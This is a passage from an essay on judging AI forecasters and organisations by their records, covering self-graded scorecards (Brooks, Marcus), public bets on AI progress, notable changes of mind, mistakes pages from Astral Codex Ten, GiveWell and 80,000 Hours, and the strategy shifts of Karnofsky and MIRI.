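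Revisions on Redwood Research's blog moved timelines both later and earlier. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) cut the estimated probability of full automation of AI research within three years by about half. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) replaced an earlier expectation that progress in 2026 would be a bit slower than in 2025 with an expectation that it would be a good deal faster, and named a past mistake. We would expect such changes of direction from a calibrated forecaster, but also from someone who overreacts to each new model. If every move later is soon followed by a move earlier, the revisions are predictable again.

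If a forecaster has repeatedly revised her dates in the same direction, readers can reasonably shift her latest date a little further that way. The shift should be smaller if she has found the cause of the pattern and changed her method, as Cotra did in 2026 when she began to give more weight to the most recent year's trend.

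## Checking scorecards, lost bets and reversals

Most people who comment on AI have never published a forecasting model, so readers can't trace their mistakes to particular inputs. Some publish dated predictions and grade the results themselves. Others bet money, and a few announce that they have changed their minds. How much credit they deserve depends partly on who wrote the questions and who judged the answers.

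### When forecasters grade themselves

The person who grades a scorecard has usually written the questions too. Anyone can get a high score by predicting that things won't happen, since most possible events don't happen in any given year. Readers should therefore compare the score with what a forecaster would have got by predicting no change every time.

Readers should check when the forecaster fixed the questions. The predictions should have a date, and the forecaster should keep later comments separate from the original wording.

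Vague predictions can affect a forecaster's score more than people expect. Suppose she makes 20 predictions, of which ten come true, five fail and five are unclear. She scores 50% if she counts the unclear ones as failures, 67% if she leaves them out and 75% if she counts them as successes. Each score is accurate under its own rule, so her scorecard is more credible if she chose the rule before she knew the results and applied it even when it lowered her score.

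### Rodney Brooks's predictions

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a research group at MIT and co-founded iRobot, keeps one of the most thorough public scorecards. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He has left the original text unchanged and adds his comments in a separate column.

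In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people make bad forecasts because they confuse processes that run at different speeds. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid demonstration, software usually takes at least 20 more to spread, and a technology needs over 50 years of wide use to reshape the economy.

He predicts that many things will happen "no earlier than" a given year, and that others will happen "by" a given year or not in his lifetime. When a date arrives, he marks the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

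A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. Brooks said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and he counts this as correct although their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He admits that the date was probably "wildly optimistic". He says the same of his dates for people on Mars, but expects to mark those predictions as "not wrong". Predictions that also give a latest date are more informative because they can be wrong if the event happens too late. He said that a major city would ban human drivers from a substantial area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031, and he now thinks this probably won't happen by 2031.

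Brooks published his latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in the summer of 2026. He graded seven more predictions before their dates had passed, leaving 19 open, including five things he doesn't expect before 2050. He gives no total of right and wrong predictions. In January, he had written that his predictions had held up pretty well, though he had been a little too optimistic overall.

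Grading a forecast before its deadline means relying on another forecast. Brooks had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten by the end of 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Brooks is very probably right, but he can't know yet.

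Whether the taxi predictions were right also depends on what counts as driverless. In 2018, Brooks meant cars that needed no human help, but remote staff sometimes guide Waymo's cars. He agreed to count such services for the 50-city prediction, which made it harder for him to be right. He had also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025, he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like this, eight years ahead of his date, but he kept the strict standard for this prediction because of the remote staff.

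He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like this, in which companies seem to have achieved something but haven't delivered what they promised. He relaxed the standard where he expected to be right anyway, but kept it where a looser one would have given him a clear miss. The strict reading is defensible, because in 2018 people took "self-driving" to mean without remote help. But if the question is only when people could hail a car with nobody in it, the prediction was far too pessimistic.

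In nearly all the errors that Brooks concedes, he was too optimistic. He expected more progress on electric cars, delivery robots and robots that help elderly people. In January 2026, he also marked himself as too optimistic about conversational agents, because language models still lacked a proper long-term memory. He admitted these errors voluntarily, but they fit his general view that technology arrives more slowly than enthusiasts claim, so admitting them does him little harm. His surprise at how quickly SpaceX increased its Falcon 9 launches, by 38% a year for eight years, is more telling because it goes against that view. But he had made no prediction about Falcon 9, so this doesn't lower his score.

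### What he concedes about language models

Brooks answers "No and yes" to the question of whether he saw large language models coming. In 2018, he predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that it would build on published work. He counts this as correct, because language models became the next big thing in 2023 and the key paper on transformers had appeared in 2017. He concedes that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. At the start of 2023, he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

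This grade looks too generous. Large language models are deep neural networks, so they are not "beyond deep learning" in the ordinary sense. Brooks had also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would carry stories that the era of deep learning was over. That prediction was about press coverage, so it could come true even while deep learning thrived. Together, the two predictions suggest that he expected progress in deep learning to stall. He has never had to mark that expectation wrong because he never wrote it down as a separate prediction.

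His new forecast about language models, which runs to the end of 2035, will be harder to grade. He expects that models able to explain which data led to which outputs will be "key" to good products, and that developers will compete over ways to keep models boxed in. The forecast contains no numbers, and people could disagree about what "key" means.

### Gary Marcus's predictions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of language models, also publishes predictions and grades them himself. His best-known claim is the title of a March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that more data and bigger networks would not make these systems reliable, and that AI would have to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. When ChatGPT and then GPT-4 came out, many critics treated the title as a failed forecast. Marcus replied that he had never said all progress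 would stop, and that by "wall" he meant persistent problems such as invented facts and bad reasoning. The essay supports this reading, but the title alone would have led readers to expect much less progress than GPT-4 showed.

In December 2022, Gary Marcus made seven predictions about GPT-4, including that it would still make stupid errors, still invent facts and not be an AGI. After the release, he judged that they had held up. He was right, but they would also have held up if GPT-4 had made a tenth as many errors. They also gave no indication that GPT-4 would do much better than its predecessor on professional exams.

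Some of his other claims are easier to check. In a 2023 discussion that Scott Aaronson published as *Will AI Destroy Us?*, Marcus said that GPT-4 played chess openings from memory but then played badly, often making illegal moves. Anyone can test this on a later model. His forecast for AI smarter than people was much less useful, because he said we weren't particularly close and it could take 10, 50, 100 or even a thousand years.

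He also said in that discussion that nobody had expected ChatGPT to spread so fast, and that he had thought Microsoft would temporarily withdraw its chatbot Sydney after it behaved strangely. Both concessions concern how people and companies behave, so they don't change his view of the technology.

Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence, and that December he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. These included predictions that AGI would not arrive that year and that AI agents would remain unreliable outside narrow uses. Many of the others were also predictions that something would not happen or that a known problem would continue, so a forecaster who predicted no change would probably have scored well too. Marcus was right to disagree with some prominent people who expected much more, including Elon Musk, but his score doesn't show that he can tell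 when a large advance is coming.

The charge that Marcus moves the standard came up in a 2022 exchange with Scott Alexander. Marcus had published questions that the language model GPT-2 got wrong. Its successor, GPT-3, answered many of them correctly, but Marcus and a colleague had since published a list of GPT-3's failures. Alexander predicted that larger models would get those right too. Marcus answered that the questions only illustrated a general weakness. Developers could train a model on published examples, he said, but the same kind of mistake would return when someone changed the wording. This is a reasonable defence of any one list, but if newer models keep answering the old questions correctly, readers need to know what result would change his mind.

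Marcus has in fact said what would. In 2022, he offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and proposed five tests:

- follow a film and explain what is going on;
- do the same for a novel;
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description;
- turn mathematical proofs in ordinary language into symbolic form.

For Musk to win the bet Marcus offered him, an AI would have to pass at least three of Marcus's tests. Musk didn't take the bet, but the tests are public and Marcus can't easily change them now. In 2024, Marcus agreed to a different bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, under which AI must manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Some of the new tasks are much harder, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. If AI passes three of the original tests but manages fewer than eight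 of the new tasks, Marcus will have been wrong in the first bet and right in the second, and both results should count in judging his record.

Going into 2026, he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, and that more researchers would work on alternatives such as neuro-symbolic AI. His central view hasn't changed since 2022, although AI looks much closer to passing the tests involving code and proofs than it did then.

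### Caplan's bet on his own exams

Bets give forecasters less control than scorecards do. Bryan Caplan, an economist known for winning public bets, gave ChatGPT his labour economics midterm, and it got a D. Barnett writes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan then told Aaronson he couldn't get excited about ChatGPT for now. Barnett thought this was a good moment to challenge him.

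Caplan set out the terms in *AI Bet!*, published in January 2023. By 30 January 2029, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, which gets one attempt at each. If it earns an A or A- on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500, and otherwise Barnett owes Caplan the same amount. Barnett paid in advance. Caplan marks the exams himself, which would be a serious weakness if Barnett could not appeal to Alex Tabarrok or another economist whom both accept. This referee can replace an exam with an earlier one.

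Caplan said that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that AI enthusiasm looked to him like mass hysteria. One reader replied that someone who always predicts disappointment will be right 95% of the time but will miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore.

Three months later, Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, where 60 was enough for an A. He had expected AI to get a C in 2023, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams has an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As is 7/64, or 11%, so his earlier forecast gave him about an 89% chance of winning. After seeing GPT-4's answers, he put his chance of winning at 10% to 15%, and only "via luck".

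Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen the exam in its training data, because he had discussed the exam on his blog. Knowledgeable friends told him that this was not the explanation, but he checked anyway. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that the model earned the top score on an exam for a completely new course.

Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." But he called GPT-4 the exception that proves the rule, so he gave up his prediction about AI and kept his general method. He did not concede the bet, partly because inflation would reduce the real value of what he had to repay. Traders on a prediction market later put his chance of winning at 7%, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Settlement depends on the six exams, so the terms let him wait until 2029.

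### Barnett's early concession

Barnett had been on the other side in his earlier bet, the one that he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to people with short timelines. They bet at even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur by 1 January 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists some of them:

- a score above 80% on every task in MMLU;
- a score above 90% on MATH;
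- a training run that used more than 10³⁰ FLOP, or hardware worth $1 billion.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 because he now expected to lose and thought a win would probably rest on a technicality. He didn't think he had lost yet. GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted it had passed 80% on all 57 tasks. He paid, and one of the winners accepted the money while reserving the right to return it if the world turned out better than expected.

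One of the two bettors, quoted on the prediction-market page, gave two reasons for the loss. His AI timelines were "simply too long", and he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. If he had extrapolated past trends, he would have seen that he was likely to lose unless progress slowed a lot. The second mistake makes the lost bet weaker evidence for short timelines, because someone with long timelines could have chosen better milestones and won.

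Barnett's later conduct suggests that his change of mind was genuine. In November 2022, he said that he would probably lose this bet, and two months later he bet Caplan that AI would improve quickly. An admission of error deserves more credit when the person then risks money on the corrected view.

### Weak points in bets

Some bets leave the verdict to one of the bettors. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world economic output is at least four times its 2024 level or no more than half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. Caplan decides whether it is plausible that either outcome happened, so Karnofsky is trusting his honesty. At these odds, Karnofsky comes out ahead on average if the chance of either outcome is above one in six. But a payout wouldn't show whether AI had been good or bad for the world,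 because either a boom or a collapse would trigger it.

Alexander won a bet on AI image generation, but he had underestimated how long the progress would take. In June 2022, he bet a commenter $100 that within three years AI would be able to draw scenes with several objects in specified positions, such as a red sphere on a blue cube. An AI had to get at least three of five prompts right. He claimed victory that September, but an independent evaluation found that the images weren't good enough. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) describes how he finally won in June 2025. In 2022, he had written that he expected such problems to go away with a few months of research.

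Nobody can collect on a bet after the world ends, so Caplan paid first in his 2017 bet with Yudkowsky. The economist Scott Sumner commented that without the public debate this was just a loan. In the same comments on Econlib (2017), Yudkowsky wrote that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, including one against AlphaGo winning its match. The lost bet supports the second-hand recollection that AlphaGo surprised him, but it doesn't show that the result changed his view of deep learning.

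### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky does. The two struggled to find something to bet on, though Christiano offered to bet on almost any measurable trend. Yudkowsky answered that he expected business as usual until the world abruptly started to end, so both of them would forecast the next few years by extending current trends. Christiano replied that in that case, if those years went as Yudkowsky expected, he shouldn't claim credit for it later.

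In late 2021, Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano published both figures in February 2022 and wrote that if it happened, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, meaning a doubling of the odds in his favour. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

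Yudkowsky had called the result at least twice as probable as Christiano had (0.16 / 0.08 = 2), so a reader should double the odds she previously gave to Yudkowsky's view against Christiano's. Odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that Yudkowsky's view was the better one, become 2 to 4, or 33%. Even odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. If no AI had reached gold, the ratio would have been 0.84 / 0.92, or about 0.91, and the odds would have moved only slightly towards Christiano.

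Yudkowsky won, but his probability was only twice Christiano's. Both men thought gold was unlikely, and Christiano's 8% was almost the same as the 8.6% from domain experts in the 2022 tournament. Yudkowsky may have privately believed a much higher figure, since he said "at least", but he can only get credit for the number he stated. The two probabilities also didn't follow strictly from the men's theories. Yudkowsky had said he would need to look into the question before giving a more precise figure, so even the factor of two may be better evidence of what they knew about Olympiad problems than of how suddenly AI will advance.

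### Hofstadter's change of mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter became famous for his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which explains minds through loops in which a system represents and acts on itself. He spent decades criticising AI programs that got results without anything he recognised as understanding. In June 2022, he wrote about asking GPT-3 absurd questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 gave a date, and he concluded that its fluent prose was startlingly hollow.

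In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that his core beliefs about the world were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. He said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction, and he called himself naive for having ruled it out. This was a major concession because his confidence that machines were far from human thought had depended on his theory of what thinking requires, and he had built much of his career on that theory.

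Hofstadter may have conceded too much. Signals travel one way through a language model while it produces each word, but that word then becomes part of the model's next input, so the whole process contains a loop. His old theory might survive in a modified form.

Hofstadter's reversal is better evidence against his old argument than for his new fear. He explained why he had been wrong to believe such AI systems couldn't think, but he argued much less for his claim that they would soon surpass people. In July 2023, he published an essay complaining that GPT-4's imitation of his writing was nothing like him. Readers who dismissed AI because Hofstadter did no longer have that reason, but they need other evidence about what will happen next.

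### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, for example, had 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016, although it was using AI widely.

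Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly when he made the forecast. He said he had been talking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The second explanation doesn't fit Hinton's original words very well. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes advising other doctors, talking to patients and doing procedures. If he was thinking only about images, he had no good reason to tell hospitals to stop training radiologists. His advice made sense only if software that did the main task better would make the whole job unnecessary. That assumption was the more serious mistake, and "too broadly" understates it.

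The advice could also have done harm. Radiologists take years to train, so if medical schools and hospitals had followed the advice, there would have been too few radiologists by the time anyone noticed the error.

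## Reading mistakes pages and strategy retrospectives

Hinton's forecast about radiologists was so famous that he was still having to explain it nine years later. Most errors get far less attention, and readers hear about them only if the source discloses them. Some writers and nonprofits list their errors on a mistakes page, and organisations sometimes publish a retrospective when a whole plan has failed. In both cases the source chooses what to include, so readers first need to know how it chose.

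### What to look for in a list of errors

A reader can get through most mistakes pages in half an hour with these questions:

- What has to go wrong before the source adds an entry, and what does it leave out on purpose?
- When did the error happen, and when did the source list it? If the gap is long, people may have relied on the error for years.
- How big was it? "We overestimated the benefit" could mean by 2% or by half.
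- Is there a link to the original, so that readers can check whether the entry describes it fairly?
- What did the source do about it, and did anyone report later on whether that worked?
- How old is the newest entry? A list that ends three years ago is no evidence about the last three years.

### Scott Alexander's list

Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes*, by Scott Alexander, is a good list to practise on. It has 57 numbered entries from October 2013 to December 2023. Alexander adds an entry when someone convinces him that he was "fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post". He leaves out spelling mistakes, mistakes in his link posts, and failed predictions.

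The last exclusion makes the list a poor guide to Alexander as an AI forecaster. Only three entries have much to do with AI. In one, he withdraws his premature claim to have won his bet on AI image generation. In another, he admits that he shouldn't have assumed that Moore's law, the historical growth rate of computing power, would hold when he projected computer hardware fifty years ahead. The third concerns an April Fools' post in which a character promises to eat his hat if a critic of people who worry about AI gives as much to charity as they do. The critic did give a lot, and Alexander posted a video of himself eating a hat.

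The eleven newest entries are below, sorted roughly by seriousness. They give a fairer picture of how serious the entries are than hand-picked examples, which would be the funniest or the most damning.

| How serious | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The post's main claim failed or became doubtful | 50, 51, 55 | He had speculated about why people born blind never develop schizophrenia, which may not be true |
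| He was unfair to a person or a study | 48, 53 | He wrongly wrote that a drug trial had failed to report its main result |
| A supporting fact or inference failed | 49, 52, 56 | He told a story about Columbus as true without hard evidence for it |
| He overstated one sentence | 57 | He doubted that a multi-billion-dollar fraud outweighed saving one life |
| He says it was not, or not exactly, a mistake | 47, 54 | He gave 60–40 odds that a drug treated COVID, and later studies found that it didn't |

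Alexander is right about the drug in entry 54, since things with a 60% chance often don't happen. Entry 47 is stranger. In June 2022, he apologised to Michael Shellenberger, a candidate for governor of California, for misdescribing his policies. A year later he read Shellenberger's book, decided the original description had been correct, and wrote that he had been wrong to call it a mistake. He left the apology in place above the retraction. Sources can also be wrong when they admit errors, especially if they give in to a complaint before checking it.

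Three of the eleven entries describe errors that damaged a post's main claim, a high share for a voluntary list. The older entries are more mixed. Alexander reversed his view that crime had not risen since Victorian times after a critic pointed out that modern medicine turns many would-be murders into attempted murders. He also retracted his claim that a "radar detector detector detector detector" exists.

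In his first four entries, he said how each mistake affected his conclusion. One reversed it, one left it unchanged, one weakened it and one strengthened it. Later he did this only occasionally, which is a pity because a reader who doesn't know the original post can't easily work out the effect.

The number of entries on the Astral Codex Ten mistakes page differs from the number of errors. At least three entries concern Scott Alexander's writing about the drug ivermectin, and in one of them he says he won't go through all the new mistakes a critic found. Number 7 is a joke in which he apologises for forgetting to include a number 7.

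Alexander listed ten entries in 2021, ten in 2022 and five in 2023, and had added no more by November 2025. He was still publishing regularly, so he probably stopped updating the list rather than stopped making mistakes.

### GiveWell's list

The charity evaluator GiveWell has the oldest list discussed here, with entries on problems dating back to 2006. In November 2025, the list had 11 major issues and 32 smaller ones. GiveWell includes problems that could affect people's impression of its work and its reliability, especially preventable ones that might make donors reconsider. It leaves out missteps that mainly reduced its productivity or growth, and small research errors that it has corrected.

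GiveWell's mistakes page still includes its most embarrassing entry. In December 2007, founders Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld promoted GiveWell in blog comments without mentioning that they worked there, and sometimes deliberately hid who they were. The board penalised them and published the penalties.

GiveWell is unusually good at stating the size of a research error. For example, it had assumed that only 5% of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would get mosquito nets from anywhere other than mass campaigns. That figure came from trials about 30 years old, and newer evidence suggests 25% to 50% for children under three. GiveWell thought correcting this could lower its estimate of the campaigns' cost-effectiveness by 15% to 30%.

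Staff found this error through "red teaming", or deliberately looking for flaws in their own organisation's work. In GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, they put the reduction at 20% to 25% and gave themselves 7 out of 10 for fixing the problem. The score is subjective, but a critic could check the percentage.

Most lists are weakest on follow-up, and GiveWell's record on it is mixed. From 2016 it left most of its reviews of possible programmes unpublished. In December 2018, it said it planned to make progress on this in 2020. In September 2023, by which time it was publishing more, it acknowledged that it had posted no update in 2020. In November 2025, it still had 22 grant pages that had missed its three-month target for publication, eight of them for grants approved more than six months earlier. A reader can see from this that the problem has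 shrunk but that GiveWell has taken much longer than planned. The delay was harder to see in the December 2024 edition, which gave no date for the promise about 2020.

GiveWell keeps old editions online, so readers can also check what has disappeared. One older edition listed a miscommunication with donors about fees and poor use of research time in 2011 among GiveWell's major issues. GiveWell now classes the first as a smaller issue and no longer lists the second. That removal fits its current rule about productivity. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, GiveWell also cut the words "with ongoing work to improve" from the heading of its entry on staff diversity, although the text underneath still calls this an area for improvement. None of these changes looks sinister.

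### What 80,000 Hours says about its AI advice

80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers and has long recommended work on AI risk. Its *Our mistakes* page collects admissions from its reviews between 2012 and 2022. The page has no stated criteria for inclusion, and many entries concern office searches, unanswered web forms and the like. 80,000 Hours stopped maintaining the list in early 2023 and now refers readers to its organisational reviews.

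The main entry on AI comes from the 2020 review. 80,000 Hours says that from about 2017 to 2019, it led its keenest readers to believe it focused on AI much more than it did. Staff member Brenton Mayer informally polled several of these readers, then asked his colleagues the same questions. The readers thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to its other priorities for the long-term future, two to five times as highly as staff did.

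In response, 80,000 Hours published broader lists of problems and careers, and a podcast episode in which Ben Garfinkel questioned the focus on AI. It decided not to announce that most people in its community should work on something else, because an earlier post of that kind had made readers overcorrect. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, it added a note to the entry saying that its recent articles had probably underemphasised AI, which it considered probably the most pressing problem of our time. So the correction may itself have gone too far, and readers know this only because of the note.

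A smaller entry, from 2018, described a mistake that affected individuals more directly. In 2017, 80,000 Hours had advised people on becoming AI safety researchers without finding out how good at computer science they needed to be. Some experts later said that a researcher should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so PhD programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten as the standard, but wasn't sure enough to tell the people it had already advised to change course. It was reassured that they had good alternatives.

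In 2019, 80,000 Hours made a riskier admission about its own usefulness, one that donors could have used as a reason to give less. Ajeya Cotra, an outsider whose forecasts appear in earlier sections, contacted some of the people whose career changes it had counted among its greatest successes. When she asked what they would have done otherwise, some gave it much less credit than it had claimed. She estimated that it had overstated its effect on the career changes it tracked by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found that year.

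The admission in the 2020 entry on AI was much easier to make, because it says that the organisation explained its priorities badly and readers misunderstood them, but leaves open whether those priorities were right. Several other entries also admit to a poor explanation rather than a mistaken view, including ones about "career capital" (skills and connections that help later in a career) and about taking a well-paid job to give the money away.

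The list also doesn't address whether 80,000 Hours was right to help AI companies recruit. Critics say this may speed up the technology it worries about. 80,000 Hours has publicly defended advertising some of these jobs, so it presumably doesn't consider this a mistake. But a reader who relied on the list for a full account of the criticism of 80,000 Hours would miss one of the main complaints.

### Ten errors out of how many?

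Readers can learn almost nothing about a source's accuracy from the length of its mistakes page alone, because hardly any of these pages give the number of claims the source made. Ten listed errors mean an error rate of at least 20% for a source that made 50 claims, and at least 0.2% for one that made 5,000.

Somebody also has to notice each error, and the source has to decide to list it. Two hypothetical sources show how these steps can hide a large difference.

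| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 5,000 | 50 |
| Claims that were wrong | 100 | 10 |
| Errors that somebody noticed | 50 | 10 |
| Errors listed | 10 | 10 |

The two sources' lists of admitted errors would look the same, even though Source A is wrong 2% of the time and admits a tenth of its errors, while Source B is wrong 20% of the time and admits them all. Which source deserves more trust depends on whether the reader cares more about the next claim being right or about hearing if it turns out wrong.

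The simplest remedy is to check a random sample of the source's claims. Checking 20 is manageable but gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Even if all 20 are correct, as many as 14% of the source's claims could be wrong, because at that error rate a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Readers can also estimate how complete a list is by checking it against errors that critics have documented. If critics have found eight clear errors and six of them are on the list, the source is probably listing about three-quarters of the errors that people notice. This method doesn't help with errors that nobody has noticed.

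An organisation can supply the missing number by reviewing a defined set of decisions, good and bad. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* does this by comparing the results of past grants with what staff had expected, usually two or three years after GiveWell made them. Readers still need to know how GiveWell chose the grants. Twelve days after publication, GiveWell found an error in one of the two reviews, rechecked both, and added a dated note saying so.

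### When there is no list

The lack of a mistakes page is weak evidence against a source, because hardly anyone keeps one. The practice seems to have spread within effective altruism, the movement for using evidence to do the most good, since Giving Green's *Our Mistakes* (2022) acknowledges that other organisations in the movement inspired it. A newspaper or a university laboratory may be just as careful but publish its corrections next to the original articles.

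The lack of a mistakes page is only weak evidence that an organisation is careless. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of careful organisations and 5% of careless ones keep such a page. Finding one would multiply the odds that the organisation is careful by four. But 80% of careful organisations and 95% of careless ones would have no page, so finding none would multiply the odds of carelessness by only about 1.2. The absence would be stronger evidence if the organisation had kept a page for years and then deleted it.

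A list of mistakes is no substitute for good work either. Giving What We Can's *Our mistakes* warns that it is not exhaustive and recommends that people also look directly at what the organisation has produced.

### Karnofsky's change of mind about AI risk

Organisations and their leaders tend to write retrospectives when they admit that a whole strategy was wrong, because a list of separate errors is a poor format for that. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), Karnofsky announced that he had reversed his position on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives the details.

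Karnofsky had known about MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, since 2007, and in 2012 he published a long critique of it. He thought MIRI wrongly assumed that future AI would be an "agent", which pursues goals by acting in the world, rather than a "tool", which gives people information and leaves the decisions to them. He also noted that MIRI had no impressive achievements and no endorsements from relevant experts. He took the experts' silence to mean that they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to give. His best guess was that these concerned the distinction between tools and agents.

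After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he heard that many AI researchers were uninterested in AI risk, or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. By June 2014, he was writing that the lack of activity probably didn't come from justified confidence. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky says he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky saw no researcher use his argument about tools. After a conference in early 2015, he concluded that his guess about hidden counterarguments had proved wrong.

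He had also learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get a reward. Both made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people would struggle to understand the inner workings of such systems.

His conduct changed a lot. In 2015, Open Philanthropy funded a programme of research grants on AI safety run by another nonprofit, and hired someone to survey the field. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it planned to make AI risk a major priority that year. (Yudkowsky's later complaint about its timelines concerns what it believed after this reversal.)

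This is a good admission because Karnofsky identifies the faulty step, which was reading silence as disagreement. He also now treats a lack of expert endorsements as weaker evidence against an idea. Newcomers who follow Goldman's advice to look for agreement among experts could easily make the mistake Karnofsky made in 2012.

But most of the evidence that changed his mind was about people rather than AI. He learned who took the risk seriously and who had no reply. He also says that he had come to think better of the effective altruism community, which made him more inclined to trust arguments associated with it. If that community had a blind spot, this trust would make him more likely to share it. He deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers should still consider that it may have biased him.

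### MIRI's failed research programme

By 2020, Open Philanthropy was MIRI's largest supporter. It gave $4.38 million that year, about two-thirds of the donations MIRI listed in its annual update, *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). In the same update, MIRI announced that its main research programme had "largely failed".

MIRI had started the programme in 2017 to find a new basis for building AI whose goals people could control. This basis would not depend on gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making many small adjustments. The researchers kept most of the work private. In December 2019, they still felt they were making steady progress, though the concrete results had disappointed them.

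A year later Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the programme to keep putting their main efforts into it. He said they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard the problem was. He didn't know whether the cause was their execution of the plan, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the work, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI's spending changed much less. It spent slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, more than planned because of the pandemic, and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. It held no formal fundraiser that winter and said it would make its case to donors when its plans were firmer.

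Telling donors that your main project has failed is risky, and Soares did it without blaming anyone else. The admission is hard to learn from, though. Outsiders couldn't see most of the research, so they can't judge which of his three explanations is right. A research plan can also be worth trying even if it fails, and Soares left open whether the 2017 decision had been a mistake.

MIRI added that it was at least as pessimistic about other people's approaches as before. That is consistent, since one method's failure doesn't make the others better. But MIRI had lost confidence in its own main alternative and had no replacement.

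### From research to persuasion

MIRI adopted the replacement in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 strategy update. MIRI repeated the verdict on the 2017 programme in that update, and said that if an old belief or strategy turned out to be wrong, its people should simply drop it and move on.

MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that research on controlling AI was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. He had some hope that governments might now be willing to act, because policymakers and the public had begun to discuss extinction risk more often and more sensibly after ChatGPT came out. MIRI therefore decided to press for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and to explain its views to a broad audience. It would also continue some research, but expected this to be a lower priority. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book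 for general readers fits this plan.

Several commenters praised MIRI's humility. One warned that MIRI would probably fail at politics and only put people off technical research. Another asked how a research organisation could become good at policy.

MIRI justified the shift largely by a change in the world. On this view, neglecting public persuasion was not a mistake, because it had been close to hopeless before ChatGPT. *The problem of graceful deference*, a 2025 post by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, argues instead that the people working on AI risk put too much into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build AGI. He traces this to Yudkowsky's influence as a founder of the field, but blames everyone who deferred to him, including himself. If someone had asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would have given a chain of reasons about the design of AI. He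 now wishes he had said that it was mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it, it seemed interesting, and he knew mathematics.

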